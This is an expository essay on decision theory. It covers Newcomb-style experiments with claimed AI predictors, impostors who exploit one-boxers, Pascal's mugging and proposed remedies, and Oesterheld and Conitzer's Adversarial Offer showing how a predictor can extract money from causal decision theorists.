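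In that study, 41 of the 100 people who heard about the AI system took only Box B, compared with 26 of another 100 who heard that a random picker wheel had determined the contents. A second study, with 601 participants, found a larger gap. Between 42% and 45% took one box with the supposed AI predictor, compared with 15.3% when the contents were described as random. No theory recommends giving up the dollar in the random case, so some of the one-boxing must come from confusion, a taste for gambling or something else unrelated to prediction. The difference between the groups, 15 to 30 percentage points, is therefore a better measure of the claim's effect than the total share who took one box.

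A more elaborate pretence of prediction did not lead more participants to take one box. In the second study, some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot, which asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitudes to luck and regret. The experimenters instructed it to finish by implying that it knew what the participant would do next. In this group 42% took one box, compared with 45% of those who heard only that an AI system had made a prediction.

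Before learning the outcome, participants in the second study estimated how often the system would match their choice. The averages were 62% and 63% in the two AI groups, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, which counts against the view that one-boxers are simply more gullible. With prizes of $1 and $3, an EDT agent takes one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above two-thirds, assuming that it is the same for both choices. At 62.5%, one box is worth $1.88 and both are worth $2.13. Some individuals may have given higher estimates, but the average one-boxer's estimate was too low to justify taking one box, even by evidential standards.

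Naito and Shirado interpret the results as a shift towards evidential reasoning, which they don't regard as irrational in itself. They found no link between one-boxing and beliefs about free will. People with higher AI literacy scores were more likely to take one box, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the effect either.

They estimate that one-boxing cut earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the system "predicted". About 43% of participants in the AI groups took one box. Each of them gives up $1 of a possible $4 if Box B is always full, and the only dollar available if it is always empty. An impostor of the kind in the first illustration leaves the box empty, which causes the larger percentage loss.

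In a further study, experience helped only partly. Participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. For 101 of them, the system forecast "both" every time, so anyone who took one box got nothing. The share who took one box fell over the rounds, but 30.6% still did so in the last one. By then the system was right about more than two-thirds of this group, although its forecast had never changed. A fraud could truthfully advertise that figure, but it would be useless to a one-boxer because the system was wrong about everyone who took one box.

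The effect also occurs when the predictors are human. Naito and Shirado gave 303 people hypothetical stories in which an employer, a phone company or a freelancing platform had predicted their behaviour. In one story, a job candidate had to decide whether to turn down an interview because another company might already have rejected anyone it expected to take the interview. Participants made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with a prediction by AI and 36.6% with one by human experts.

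Small changes in wording can greatly affect how people respond to a predictor. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two experiments with an imaginary game show. A machine had made two million predictions without an error, and contestants could take or refuse $1,000. In the first experiment, 84.8% of 99 participants refused the money, the equivalent of one-boxing. In the second, 33.7% of 92 did.

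The second version added a sentence saying that the machine gathered its information before the show. It also asked participants what they would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas the first had asked only about cases where it was right. The researchers suspect that these extra questions made the larger difference, because they reminded people that the money either was already in their account or wasn't. The second version also recruited people through a different website, and both experiments excluded about 71% of participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. So the proportion of people who "naturally" one-box is hard to estimate, and even a flawless record of two million predictions doesn't determine what people will choose.

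Researchers have also put Newcomb-like questions to language models. DTBench, a dataset described by the research organisation Epoch AI, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, reports that Oesterheld and his co-authors found in December 2024 that models with a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to one-box. It also mentions an informal test from June 2025 in which every model took one box. The post's author then questioned seven models that were current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all of them took one box. When the author reduced the million to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to both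 boxes, as EDT recommends unless the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. These were a few informal conversations, and Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor is accurate, so the answers don't show how readily a model would believe someone who falsely claimed to predict it.

### Why a reputation for paying attracts impostors

The calculations so far treat the proportion of impostors as fixed, but in practice it depends on how people respond to them. A fraud who asked each of Naito and Shirado's participants for a dollar might collect about 43 cents per person, which would be a good return on an automated message.

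In a third illustration, a real predictor with 99% accuracy visits a woman once a year, and everyone knows she leaves her $1,000 with anyone who claims to predict her. A visit costs an impostor $1 in time and travel, so he makes $999 each time. More impostors come, and each one lowers q, the probability that the next caller is real. Once 979 impostors call for every real predictor, q is 1/980, which is the threshold for 99% accuracy. Over those 980 visits she gives up $980,000, of which the impostors take $979,000, and one-boxing raises her expected winnings from the real predictor by the same $980,000.

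An EDT agent who keeps track of q stops paying at this point. She does no worse on average than someone who always refuses, so nobody can keep taking her money indefinitely this way. But impostors can still take as much as she stood to gain from real predictors. To make the impostors' visits unprofitable, she would have to pay fewer than one caller in a thousand.

The impostors have also exploited her, in the sense that each could count on a gain from her even though she was free to keep her money. Similarly, a shop manager who accepts returns without a receipt knows that some customers are cheating, but may still be right to keep the policy as long as honest customers bring in more than the cheats take out.

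The original formula also needs a correction when impostors choose their victims. It assumed that your choice was no evidence about whether the caller is real. If impostors seek out people who pay, then finding yourself willing to pay is evidence that you are on their list. Let q₁ be the probability that the caller is real given that you take one box, and q₂ the probability given that you take both. An EDT agent should take one box only if

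q₁ × R − q₂ × (1 − R) > 1,000 / 1,000,000

Suppose that hardly anyone bothers to defraud people who refuse, so that q₂ is 50%, while q₁ is only 0.1%. With R at 0.99, one box is worth $990 and both are worth $6,000. EDT now recommends refusing because the agent treats her choice as evidence, which is the habit that was supposed to make her easy to exploit. An impostor who picks out payers has, in a way, predicted them correctly, but he hasn't put any money in the box.

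Goetz recommends a reputation for one-boxing in repeated dealings, because it may convince people that you will keep your word even when doing so is to your disadvantage. That is sensible where the promises made to you can be checked, but among strangers whose claims can't be checked, the same reputation makes you a target for fraud.

### What would justify believing him

A claimant has to show both that he can predict you and that he filled the box according to his prediction, and each claim needs its own evidence.

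You can test a self-described predictor without relying on his past customers. You could ask him to write down forecasts of 100 choices you will make over the coming weeks, each between two options you are equally likely to pick, and give them in sealed envelopes to a friend, so that he can't replace them later. If he gets 77 right, that exact score is nearly five million times more likely from someone with 77% accuracy than from someone guessing. Even if you first put the chance of such ability at one in a million, you should now think it is about five times more likely than luck. The test still leaves some doubt, because someone who can predict what you order for lunch may not be able to predict what you will do with a million dollars at stake.

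To check the money, you need someone you trust to hold the boxes. A bank could record the contents before each participant chooses and publish the results afterwards, including what was in the opaque boxes of people who took both. You or the bank should pick the participants, so that the claimant cannot supply his own. If one-boxers chosen this way regularly find a million dollars, you can rule out an impostor who leaves every box empty. Because the bank holds the boxes, the claimant also cannot switch the contents after a participant chooses. This removes a CDT agent's reason for taking one box, but not an EDT agent's.

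Neal mentions "guarantees of authenticity" that an honest predictor might offer, without saying what they would be. For example, the claimant could deposit $10,000 with the bank and forfeit it if an auditor finds that he made no forecast. An honest predictor loses nothing by agreeing. An impostor who stands to gain $1,000 from you loses money on average if the auditor catches him more than one time in eleven. The deposit therefore discourages impostors from approaching you, which raises q even before any audit.

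Some claims are harder to check because the claimant never filled a box that you could inspect. In the problem called counterfactual mugging, a stranger asks you to pay because a coin landed one way, and says that he would have rewarded you had it landed the other. A claimant who refuses every test can still promise a larger prize, which lowers the credence he needs from you and costs him nothing if he never intends to pay.

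## Handling claims of enormous stakes

An agent who maximises expected value pays a price c for a promised benefit V whenever her credence in the promise exceeds c/V. If a man asks her for $100 and says the prize is $10,000, she pays if her credence in his story is above 1%. If he says the prize is $1 billion, a credence above one in 10 million is enough. A claimant who multiplies his promise by a thousand therefore divides the credence he needs by a thousand, without producing any more evidence.

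The extreme version of this is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in a 2007 blog post of that title. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies a religious life. The mugger, by contrast, promises or threatens only finite amounts.

### How the mugger wins

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over a wallet containing 10 livres, promising to bring back more tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the man would return with ten times the money. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the money, but ordinary scepticism still protects Pascal, whose credence drops because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres.

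The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Pascal values his 10 livres as much as one happy day of life, and for him 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000.

| Happy days promised | Credence needed to give up one day | Expected gain at Pascal's credence, in days |
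|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about −1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 99 |
| 10³⁰ | 1 in 10³⁰ | about 10¹⁴ |

The mugger offers Pascal 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life, and Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal becomes vulnerable when he assigns the same credence to every promise, however large, because the mugger can then name a number big enough to give handing over the wallet the higher expected value.

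Lowering the credence as the number rises is harder than it sounds. In Yudkowsky's version, a man demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he is refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

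Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If the story about magic powers takes a million bits, its probability has about 300,000 zeros after the decimal point. Multiplying that probability by 3^^^^3, the claimed number of victims, still gives a number far too large to write out. Adding another arrow would take only a few more bits, so the probability would fall by a modest factor while the number of victims would grow by an incomparably larger one.

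Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculates in this way, because it would not dismiss the mugger as a person would. He said he would rather doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory account of where the calculation goes wrong.

### Where the fault lies

Neither mugger claims to have predicted anybody. If he has the powers he claims, handing over the money causes the benefit or prevents the deaths. If he doesn't, paying achieves nothing. Paying is also no evidence about whether he has them, so CDT and EDT give the possibilities the same weights and both recommend paying, as does FDT. Since two-boxers and one-boxers would both pay, the case is an objection to maximising expected value without any limit on value, not to taking predictions into account.

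A mugger can also disguise his demand as a Newcomb-like problem by telling his victim that he arranged the reward yesterday if he foresaw that she would pay. A CDT agent refuses if she is certain that paying cannot affect what he arranged. But if she thinks there is even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of some trick or of backward causation, he can offset those odds by promising her more than 10³⁰ days.

Enormous claims also remove an agent's usual protection against impostors, which is to believe them less after each broken promise. If a broken promise makes Pascal a thousand times less confident, the mugger can come back and make up for it by adding more than three zeros to his offer.

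A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that if people can control you by naming big numbers, others will find out and do the same. This is a good reason for most people to refuse, but it doesn't help an agent who places no limit on how valuable an outcome can be. The money that later muggers would take from her is a finite loss, and the present mugger can name a number large enough to outweigh it.

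### Putting a ceiling on value

A utility function is bounded if no outcome can score above a fixed ceiling or below a fixed floor. Suppose Pascal's ceiling is the value of a million happy days, about 2,700 years. No promise is then worth more to him than a million days, so he needs a credence of at least one in a million before he gives up one day. His actual credence is ten billion times smaller. A floor protects him from threats in the same way. Diminishing returns without a ceiling are not enough, because the mugger can offset them by promising more.

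The drawback of bounded utility is that an agent close to her upper bound hardly cares about further gains. If her utility levels off at around a billion lives saved, she sees little difference between saving 2 billion people and saving 10 billion, and will give up the chance to save the extra 8 billion to avoid a slight risk.

Bounded utility can also lead an agent who cares about total welfare to choose an option that gives everyone less expected welfare. Suppose she must choose between two coin tosses. The first decides whether Ann or Bob gets 10 units of welfare, while the other gets nothing. The second gives them 10.2 units each on heads and nothing on tails. Each person expects 5 units from the first toss and 5.1 from the second. But the first guarantees a total of 10, while the second gives an even chance of 20.4 or nothing. If her utility is already levelling off, she chooses the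 first. Every bounded utility function that rises with total welfare leads to a choice like this for some amounts.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another response is to leave value unlimited but treat some probabilities as zero. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen calls this probability discounting, the view that we should ignore tiny probabilities in practical decisions. She says people have proposed it for cases like Pascal's mugging. For example, if Pascal ignores anything less likely than one in a billion, and he thinks the mugger's claim is less likely than that, he keeps his wallet.

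The rule needs a way to decide what counts as one possibility. A one-in-a-million risk of death might consist of 10,000 different accidents, each with a probability of one in 10 billion. Someone who checked each accident against the threshold would ignore the whole risk.

Probability discounting can also make an agent exploitable. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on whether such cases can justify expected utility theory, adds that she must know in advance what decisions she will face, since otherwise her loss might show only that she was badly informed.

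Suppose Beth ignores probabilities below one in a billion. A dealer will spin a wheel with 10,000 numbers and give her $1,000 if it lands on 7. She knows that he will then offer to exchange the $1,000 for a ticket with one chance in a million of winning $1 trillion. After a 7 she would accept, because one in a million is above her threshold and the ticket's expected value is $1 million. Before the spin, however, her chance of winning the trillion is only one in 10 billion, so she ignores it. To her, the exchange would then give up a one-in-10,000 chance of $1,000, worth 10 cents, for nothing. She therefore pays the dealer five cents not to make the offer, even though she could keep any $1,000 prize for free by turning the offer down.

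Beth could avoid this by making a plan before the spin and sticking to it. But if she judges every choice as part of a plan made long ago, she has to ignore many serious possibilities, because almost any specific event seems extremely improbable far enough in advance.

*Money pumping*, a LessWrong post, argues that agents are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they depart from the standard axioms of expected utility. Beth departs from them only when probabilities are close to or below her threshold, so the dealer must know that threshold and construct a gamble around it. The mugger needs no such knowledge and can take money from an agent who satisfies the axioms perfectly. This is not a money pump, because Pascal is buying a chance that he values at more than its price, rather than paying to end up where he started.

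Ceilings and thresholds share a difficulty. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. For example, someone with one happy year for certain could exchange it for a 99% chance of ten happy years, then exchange that for a prize ten times larger at 99% of the previous probability, and so on. After 3,666 exchanges, the chance of winning anything is below one in 10 quadrillion.

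Suppose each exchange is an improvement and preferences are transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The final gamble is then better than the certain year, and accepting this is reckless. An agent with a ceiling or a threshold refuses some exchange, which is timid, because she gives up a vastly larger prize to avoid a slight increase in risk. An agent with non-transitive preferences can consider every exchange an improvement and still prefer the certain year to the final gamble.

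Philosophers call someone a fanatic if she would give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against fanaticism, though appealing, can't be upheld in full generality. But even a fanatic doesn't have to pay the mugger, because she may have grounds for giving the mugger's claim a probability so low that the gamble isn't worth taking.

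### Believing less as the claim grows

Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed that credence should shrink as a claim gives you more influence over other people. Suppose the fate of N people depends on one person's choice. Before you have any evidence about which person you are, your chance of being the one who decides is only about 1 in N. Let k be your credence in the rest of the mugger's story. Your credence in the whole threat is then about k/N, and the expected number of lives you save by paying is:

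(k/N) × N = k

If k is one in a quadrillion, paying saves a quadrillionth of a life in expectation whether the man threatens a thousand people or 3^^^^3, so he gains nothing by naming a larger number.

Hanson's adjustment makes it improbable that you control so much of the universe, but still allows the universe to be as large as the evidence suggests. Yudkowsky had considered a broader penalty on hypotheses that need enormous amounts of computation, but he worried that it would favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

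The argument depends on counting people. A commenter in *Tactics against antipascal mugging*, a LessWrong thread, pointed out that it doesn't apply if the mugger threatens one person with suffering of intensity 3^^^3. Bostrom's mugger also avoids it by promising all the happy days to Pascal himself. Pascal could count days instead of people, since he would meet the mugger on only one of his quintillion days, but there is no similar count for intensity.

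The adjustment also has the strange consequence that, if the mugger produces strong enough evidence, the agent should pay him while remaining almost certain that he is lying. In a later post, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky explains that the agent should give the mugger importance in exact proportion to the strength of his evidence, whatever number he names. Suppose the mugger does something that is a quadrillion times more likely if his story is true. With k at one in a quadrillion, paying now saves about one life in expectation, which is worth far more than five dollars. The agent should therefore pay, even though her credence in the threat is still only about 1 in N. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind unsatisfactory, but he sees no better starting point than a penalty for influence combined with a penalty for complexity.

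*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, also argues for a prior that falls in inverse proportion to the promised payoff V, to bound the losses. The rate matters because if credence is proportional to 1/V^0.9 instead, a promise of 10⁴⁰ days still has an expected value of about 10⁴ days, and the mugger can raise that by promising more.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger is to be extremely confident that he is lying or mistaken. The post acknowledges that an agent with this confidence may still take some long shots, and that strong evidence could make the huge possibilities relevant to its decision again. These drawbacks seem tolerable, because the mugger would then need to produce evidence and not just a larger number.

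### Claimants who cancel out

People often answer Pascal's wager by imagining other gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Similarly, the mugger might kill the 3^^^^3 people only if you pay. One of Yudkowsky's commenters compared the threat to the possibility that typing QWERTYUIOP causes a catastrophe in some world outside ours. Nobody avoids typing those letters, because typing them might just as well prevent a catastrophe.

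Another commenter replied that the mugger has at least said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others answered that this may not hold for a being from outside the Matrix, or for a man who opens with an outrageous lie for profit. These are reasons to think that paying is about as likely to kill people as to save them, but with stakes this large the two probabilities have to be exactly equal to cancel out. If 10⁵⁰ lives are at stake, and the chance that paying saves them exceeds the chance that it kills them by only 10⁻³³, the expected gain from paying is still 10¹⁷ lives.

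The expected gains and losses may not even have a definite total. If ever less probable hypotheses involve ever larger gains and losses, and the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the running total swings back and forth without settling, and the agent is left with no recommendation. A commenter in the thread on *Tactics against antipascal mugging* considered this worse than the mugging itself, where she can at least pay.

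LessWrong users applied the same idea to counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss problem in which Omega rewards only people it predicts would pay when the toss goes against them. They imagined a rival, No-mega, who rewards people it predicts would refuse to pay Omega. Either disposition misses out on one of the rewards, so the best one depends on whether Omega or No-mega is more common.

One participant argued that for every mind-reader who might reward a disposition, there is an equally likely one who would punish it, so they cancel out. He exempted Omega because it is honest by stipulation, and an opposite mind-reader who described itself in the same words would be lying. This preserves the verdict inside the thought experiment, but nobody has shown that the probabilities match outside it, and he admitted he was uneasy about what happens at high stakes if they don't.

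### What helps against a modest impostor

Most impostors promise far less than quintillions of days. If a man asks for $100 in return for a supposed $10,000, the promised sum is well below any plausible ceiling on value, so bounded utility doesn't protect you from him. Ignoring small probabilities would help only if your threshold were above 1%, the credence he needs you to have in his claim, and someone who ignored every risk below 1% would have little reason to insure her house against fire.

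Hanson's argument doesn't apply to a man who promises $10,000 either, because that sum doesn't give anybody unusual influence over the world. But believing larger promises less is useful at any scale. If your credence is 0.1% when he promises $10,000 and falls in proportion as he promises more, his offer is never worth more than $10 to you. Pascal reasoned this way about the 20,000 livres, because few people have that much money and fewer would give it to a stranger.

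Opposite claimants work better here than against the mugger, because they don't have to cancel exactly. Suppose an EDT agent thinks there is a 1.2% chance that the man paid $10,000 to people he predicted would agree, and a 0.5% chance that he paid it to people he predicted would refuse. If she regards him as an accurate predictor in both cases, she values agreeing at about $70 more than refusing, before the price. Since the price is $100, she keeps her money. She would need some reason to believe in the second possibility, though, and people who ask strangers for money rarely reward refusals.

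## Testing causal decision theory against a seller who can predict the buyer

Doubting predictions protects an agent from people who cannot really predict him. CDT gives predictions almost no weight, which seems a simpler defence, but in matching pennies this seemed to let an opponent who really can predict its followers' choices exploit them. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give an exact argument for that suspicion in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

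### Two boxes at a dollar each

In their case, the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers Box 1 and Box 2 for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, as the buyer knows, and he has no means of choosing at random that she can't foresee. His net result depends on his choice and her prediction:

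| | She predicted Box 1 | She predicted Box 2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy Box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, the seller receives $1 and there is a 25% chance that the box contains $3 of her money. Her average gain is therefore

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

The buyer loses the same amount on average, although he would have lost nothing if he had walked away. An EDT agent does the same calculation as the seller and walks away.

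A CDT buyer doesn't use his choice as evidence, so he needs his credences about the prediction before he takes that choice into account. Let p₁ be his credence that she predicted Box 1, p₂ that she predicted Box 2, and p₀ that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted Box 1, so he gives it a probability of p₀ + p₂. He gives Box 2 a probability of p₀ + p₁. The three credences add up to 1, so the two probabilities together come to

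(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The buyer's probabilities that each of the two boxes contains $3 add up to at least 1, so he gives at least one box a probability of at least one half. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. He therefore buys a box whatever his credences are, even though he loses 25 cents on average.

Once the buyer has paid, he knows which box he chose, so he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and has an expected value of only 75 cents. He could have foreseen that he would regret the purchase, but under CDT, as Oesterheld and Conitzer understand it, he should still buy.

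A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say in her defence that the predictor offered her worse options than the one-boxer had. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can't use this defence, because he had the option of losing nothing and turned it down. The seller therefore exploits him in the sense defined at the start. The seller also makes money by setting up the Adversarial Offer, whereas nobody has a reason to stage Newcomb's problem, since the predictor can only lose money.

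### How little prediction the seller needs

A seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is any positive number, and puts x dollars in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer values one of the boxes at x/2 − 1 or more, so he buys if x is above 2. The seller's average profit is 1 − (1/2 − ε)x, which is positive if x is below 2/(1 − 2ε). She can therefore make money with any x in the range

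2 < x < 2 / (1 − 2ε)

If the seller predicts correctly 51% of the time, the range runs from $2 to about $2.04. At $2.02, the buyer expects to gain at least a cent, but the seller gains about a cent on average. The buyer avoids an average loss only if the seller can't predict the buyer's choice any better than chance.

Most people are more predictable than that, even when it hurts them. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, where many players fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

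The clearest case is a buyer that is a deterministic computer program, which always gives the same output for the same input. A seller who has its source code can run a copy on a description of the offer, see which box it buys, and leave that box empty. Her prediction is then always right, and she makes a dollar on every sale. A defender of CDT could say that a program this predictable doesn't really follow CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory because it would mean that no program with readable code could follow the theory, even if its programmer implemented the formula faithfully. They add that someone could in principle build an atom-by-atom copy of any physical agent that chooses deterministically and use it to predict the agent's choice, though not with current technology.

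### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses only on average, and a CDT agent might object that the two theories disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case to one where the loss is certain.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will present the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers not to present them if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows all the rules, but he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

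On Monday, a CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance. He treats that future purchase like any other uncertain event, so he sees that the box will probably be empty. His expected return from the purchase is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and he pays $0.20 to avoid it. He has lost 20 cents for certain, whereas he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. The two offers are a Dutch book, a set of offers that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

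The trouble comes from what the buyer will do on Tuesday, since an agent who followed EDT on Monday and knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the fee. Oesterheld and Conitzer also answer the objection that a genuine bookmaker mustn't know more than the customer. A third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller would know no more than the buyer about what was in them.

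A simpler scheme would be to sell the box first and then charge a small fee to undo the sale, since the buyer regrets his purchase at once. But a buyer who foresees that he will undo the purchase may not make it, so the seller makes the extra offer first. Ahmed had already devised another two-stage case, in which an agent who presses a button and then accepts a bet is certain to lose $0.50. Schwarz notes that CDT recommends pressing the button only if the agent starts out less than 50% confident that the predictor expected him not to press it. The seller's scheme works regardless of the buyer's initial beliefs.

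### Death in Damascus and the price of a coin

The buyer's regret is an example of decision instability, in which settling on an option makes another option look better. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory. Death keeps an appointment book that correctly lists where each person will die. You meet him in Damascus, and he tells you that he has an appointment with you tomorrow. You can stay or flee to Aleppo. Whichever city you choose, your decision gives you reason to think that the book lists that city, so you would rather be in the other one.

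Some causal decision theorists let the agent take account of these changes while deliberating. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, describes the process as a loop. You work out which option currently looks best, become a little more confident that you will take it, revise your beliefs about where Death will be, and start again. You stop when another round would change nothing. If survival is worth 100 and death 0, you stop when you are 50% confident that you will go to each city, and you value both options at 50. EDT also assigns the options equal value, but that value is 0, because you are sure to meet Death wherever you go.

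A seller can exploit that difference in value. The version of the *Death in Damascus* problem on LessWrong includes a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if the buyer survives. A CDT agent who does not update on his own choice buys the ticket as he chooses a city, because at even odds of survival he values it at $5.50. Once he has chosen, he expects to die and thinks the ticket is worthless, so the seller can buy it back for a cent and keep 99 cents.

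The instability remains even when fleeing carries a small penalty. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) values survival at 10 units and subtracts 1 for fleeing. An EDT agent stays in Damascus because he expects to die either way and staying avoids the penalty. A causal agent who deliberates in the way just described ends up undecided between the two options. The paper gives his probability of fleeing as 0.474, although its payoffs and an accuracy of 99% seem to imply about 0.45. He is indifferent only when his credence that Death will be in Damascus is 55%, because the value of staying, 10 × 0.45, then equals the value of fleeing, 9 × 0.55 − 1 × 0.45.

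Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to choose your city. Death can foresee whether you will use the coin but not how it will land. As *Dicing with death*, a post on Schwarz's blog, explains, the toss should cut your chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2. Yet CDT tells you not to pay for it. Let c be your credence that Death is in Aleppo, and suppose survival is worth 10. Then:

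- staying in Damascus is worth 10c
- fleeing to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − c)
- tossing the coin is worth 5 minus the fee

The values of staying and fleeing add up to 10, so at least one option is worth 5 or more and beats the coin, however small the fee is. The Adversarial Offer uses the same arithmetic. In both cases, the agent thinks that one of his options must be reasonably good but overlooks that choosing it is evidence that it is bad.

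In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends CDT by arguing that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict so well yet be unable to foresee a coin toss. Lu thinks the case for paying becomes much less clear once we consider possible explanations, and that a causal decision theorist can perhaps accept the odd verdict. But the basic Adversarial Offer has no coin, and the seller needs only a good guess at the buyer's habits.

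### Choosing at random

The buyer could defend himself against the seller's predictions by choosing a box with a coin flip she can't foresee. If she has filled one box, he has an even chance of getting the $3 and makes 50 cents on average, which is more than the EDT agent gets by buying neither box.

But CDT doesn't tell him to use the coin. By his own estimate, a random choice between the boxes is worth the average of the two, which can't be higher than the value of the better one. He is willing to toss the coin only if he values the boxes equally. A CDT agent who breaks ties by picking the box with the lower number follows the theory just as well and loses money. The seller might also prevent ties by adding a cent to Box 1.

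The seller can try to punish randomising as well, by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. She can't foresee how the coin will land, but his decision to use it may be as predictable as any other. This doesn't reliably make her money, though, because a buyer who believes that she expected him to toss a coin will think that both boxes are probably empty, and CDT will tell him to walk away.

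A seller who can watch the buyer choose does better, because she empties both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty, so a buyer who follows CDT takes this into account. He values buying a box at random at about −$1 and never does it. As in the original case, he picks a box deliberately and loses 25 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think it less realistic for the seller to detect that the buyer is choosing at random, even in his head, than to predict his choice. They also sketch a scheme that doesn't require watching him, in which she puts more money in the boxes the more likely he thinks it is that both are empty. A private source of randomness does protect a buyer from an ordinary seller who can neither foresee it nor detect it, but only if his decision theory recommends using it, and the standard form of CDT does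 not.

### Accepting only choices that still look best

A stricter form of CDT might supply that instruction. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected value once you know you will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable because it dominates taking one.

No option is ratifiable in the basic Adversarial Offer. If the buyer knows that he will buy Box 1, Box 2 has at least a 75% chance of containing $3 and looks like the better purchase, and the reverse holds if he knows that he will buy Box 2. If he knows that he will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so he wants to buy one. If he can toss a coin that the seller cannot predict, buying each box with 50% probability is ratifiable and makes him money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, this option is no longer ratifiable, because a buyer who knows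 that he will toss a coin would rather buy nothing.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumption that CDT evaluates options by the credences the buyer had before deliberating. On the version of CDT he prefers, the option the buyer chooses must have the highest expected value at the time of choice. The buyer then can't rationally buy either box or decline both, and so should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday.

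If the seller can foresee it, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who said that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. In that case, he thinks it would be reasonable to pay the $0.20 if you knew you were going to buy a box anyway, much as you might pay to keep yourself out of a casino.

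This reply answers the charge that every form of CDT recommends the losing purchase. It is less helpful to someone programming a buyer whose code the seller has read. She has to make the program do something on Tuesday, and she can't work out what from a theory on which no option is permitted or forbidden. The judgement that buying nothing is better seems correct to me, but it needs a justification that is consistent with CDT. The obvious reason, that a buyer who picks a box should expect it to be empty, is evidential.

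A case by Dmitri Gallow, which Schwarz discusses in the same post, shows that a stable choice can also lose money. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one.

Suppose you hold Box A. If you are going to keep it, the seller probably foresaw that, so Box B contains $100 and you would gain $40 by swapping. If you are going to swap it for Box B, she probably foresaw that too, so Box A carries the debt and Box B is empty, and swapping is still $40 better than keeping. CDT therefore tells you to swap, and you remain happy with the decision afterwards. If the seller is an infallible predictor, you always lose $60, while an EDT agent keeps the first box and breaks even.

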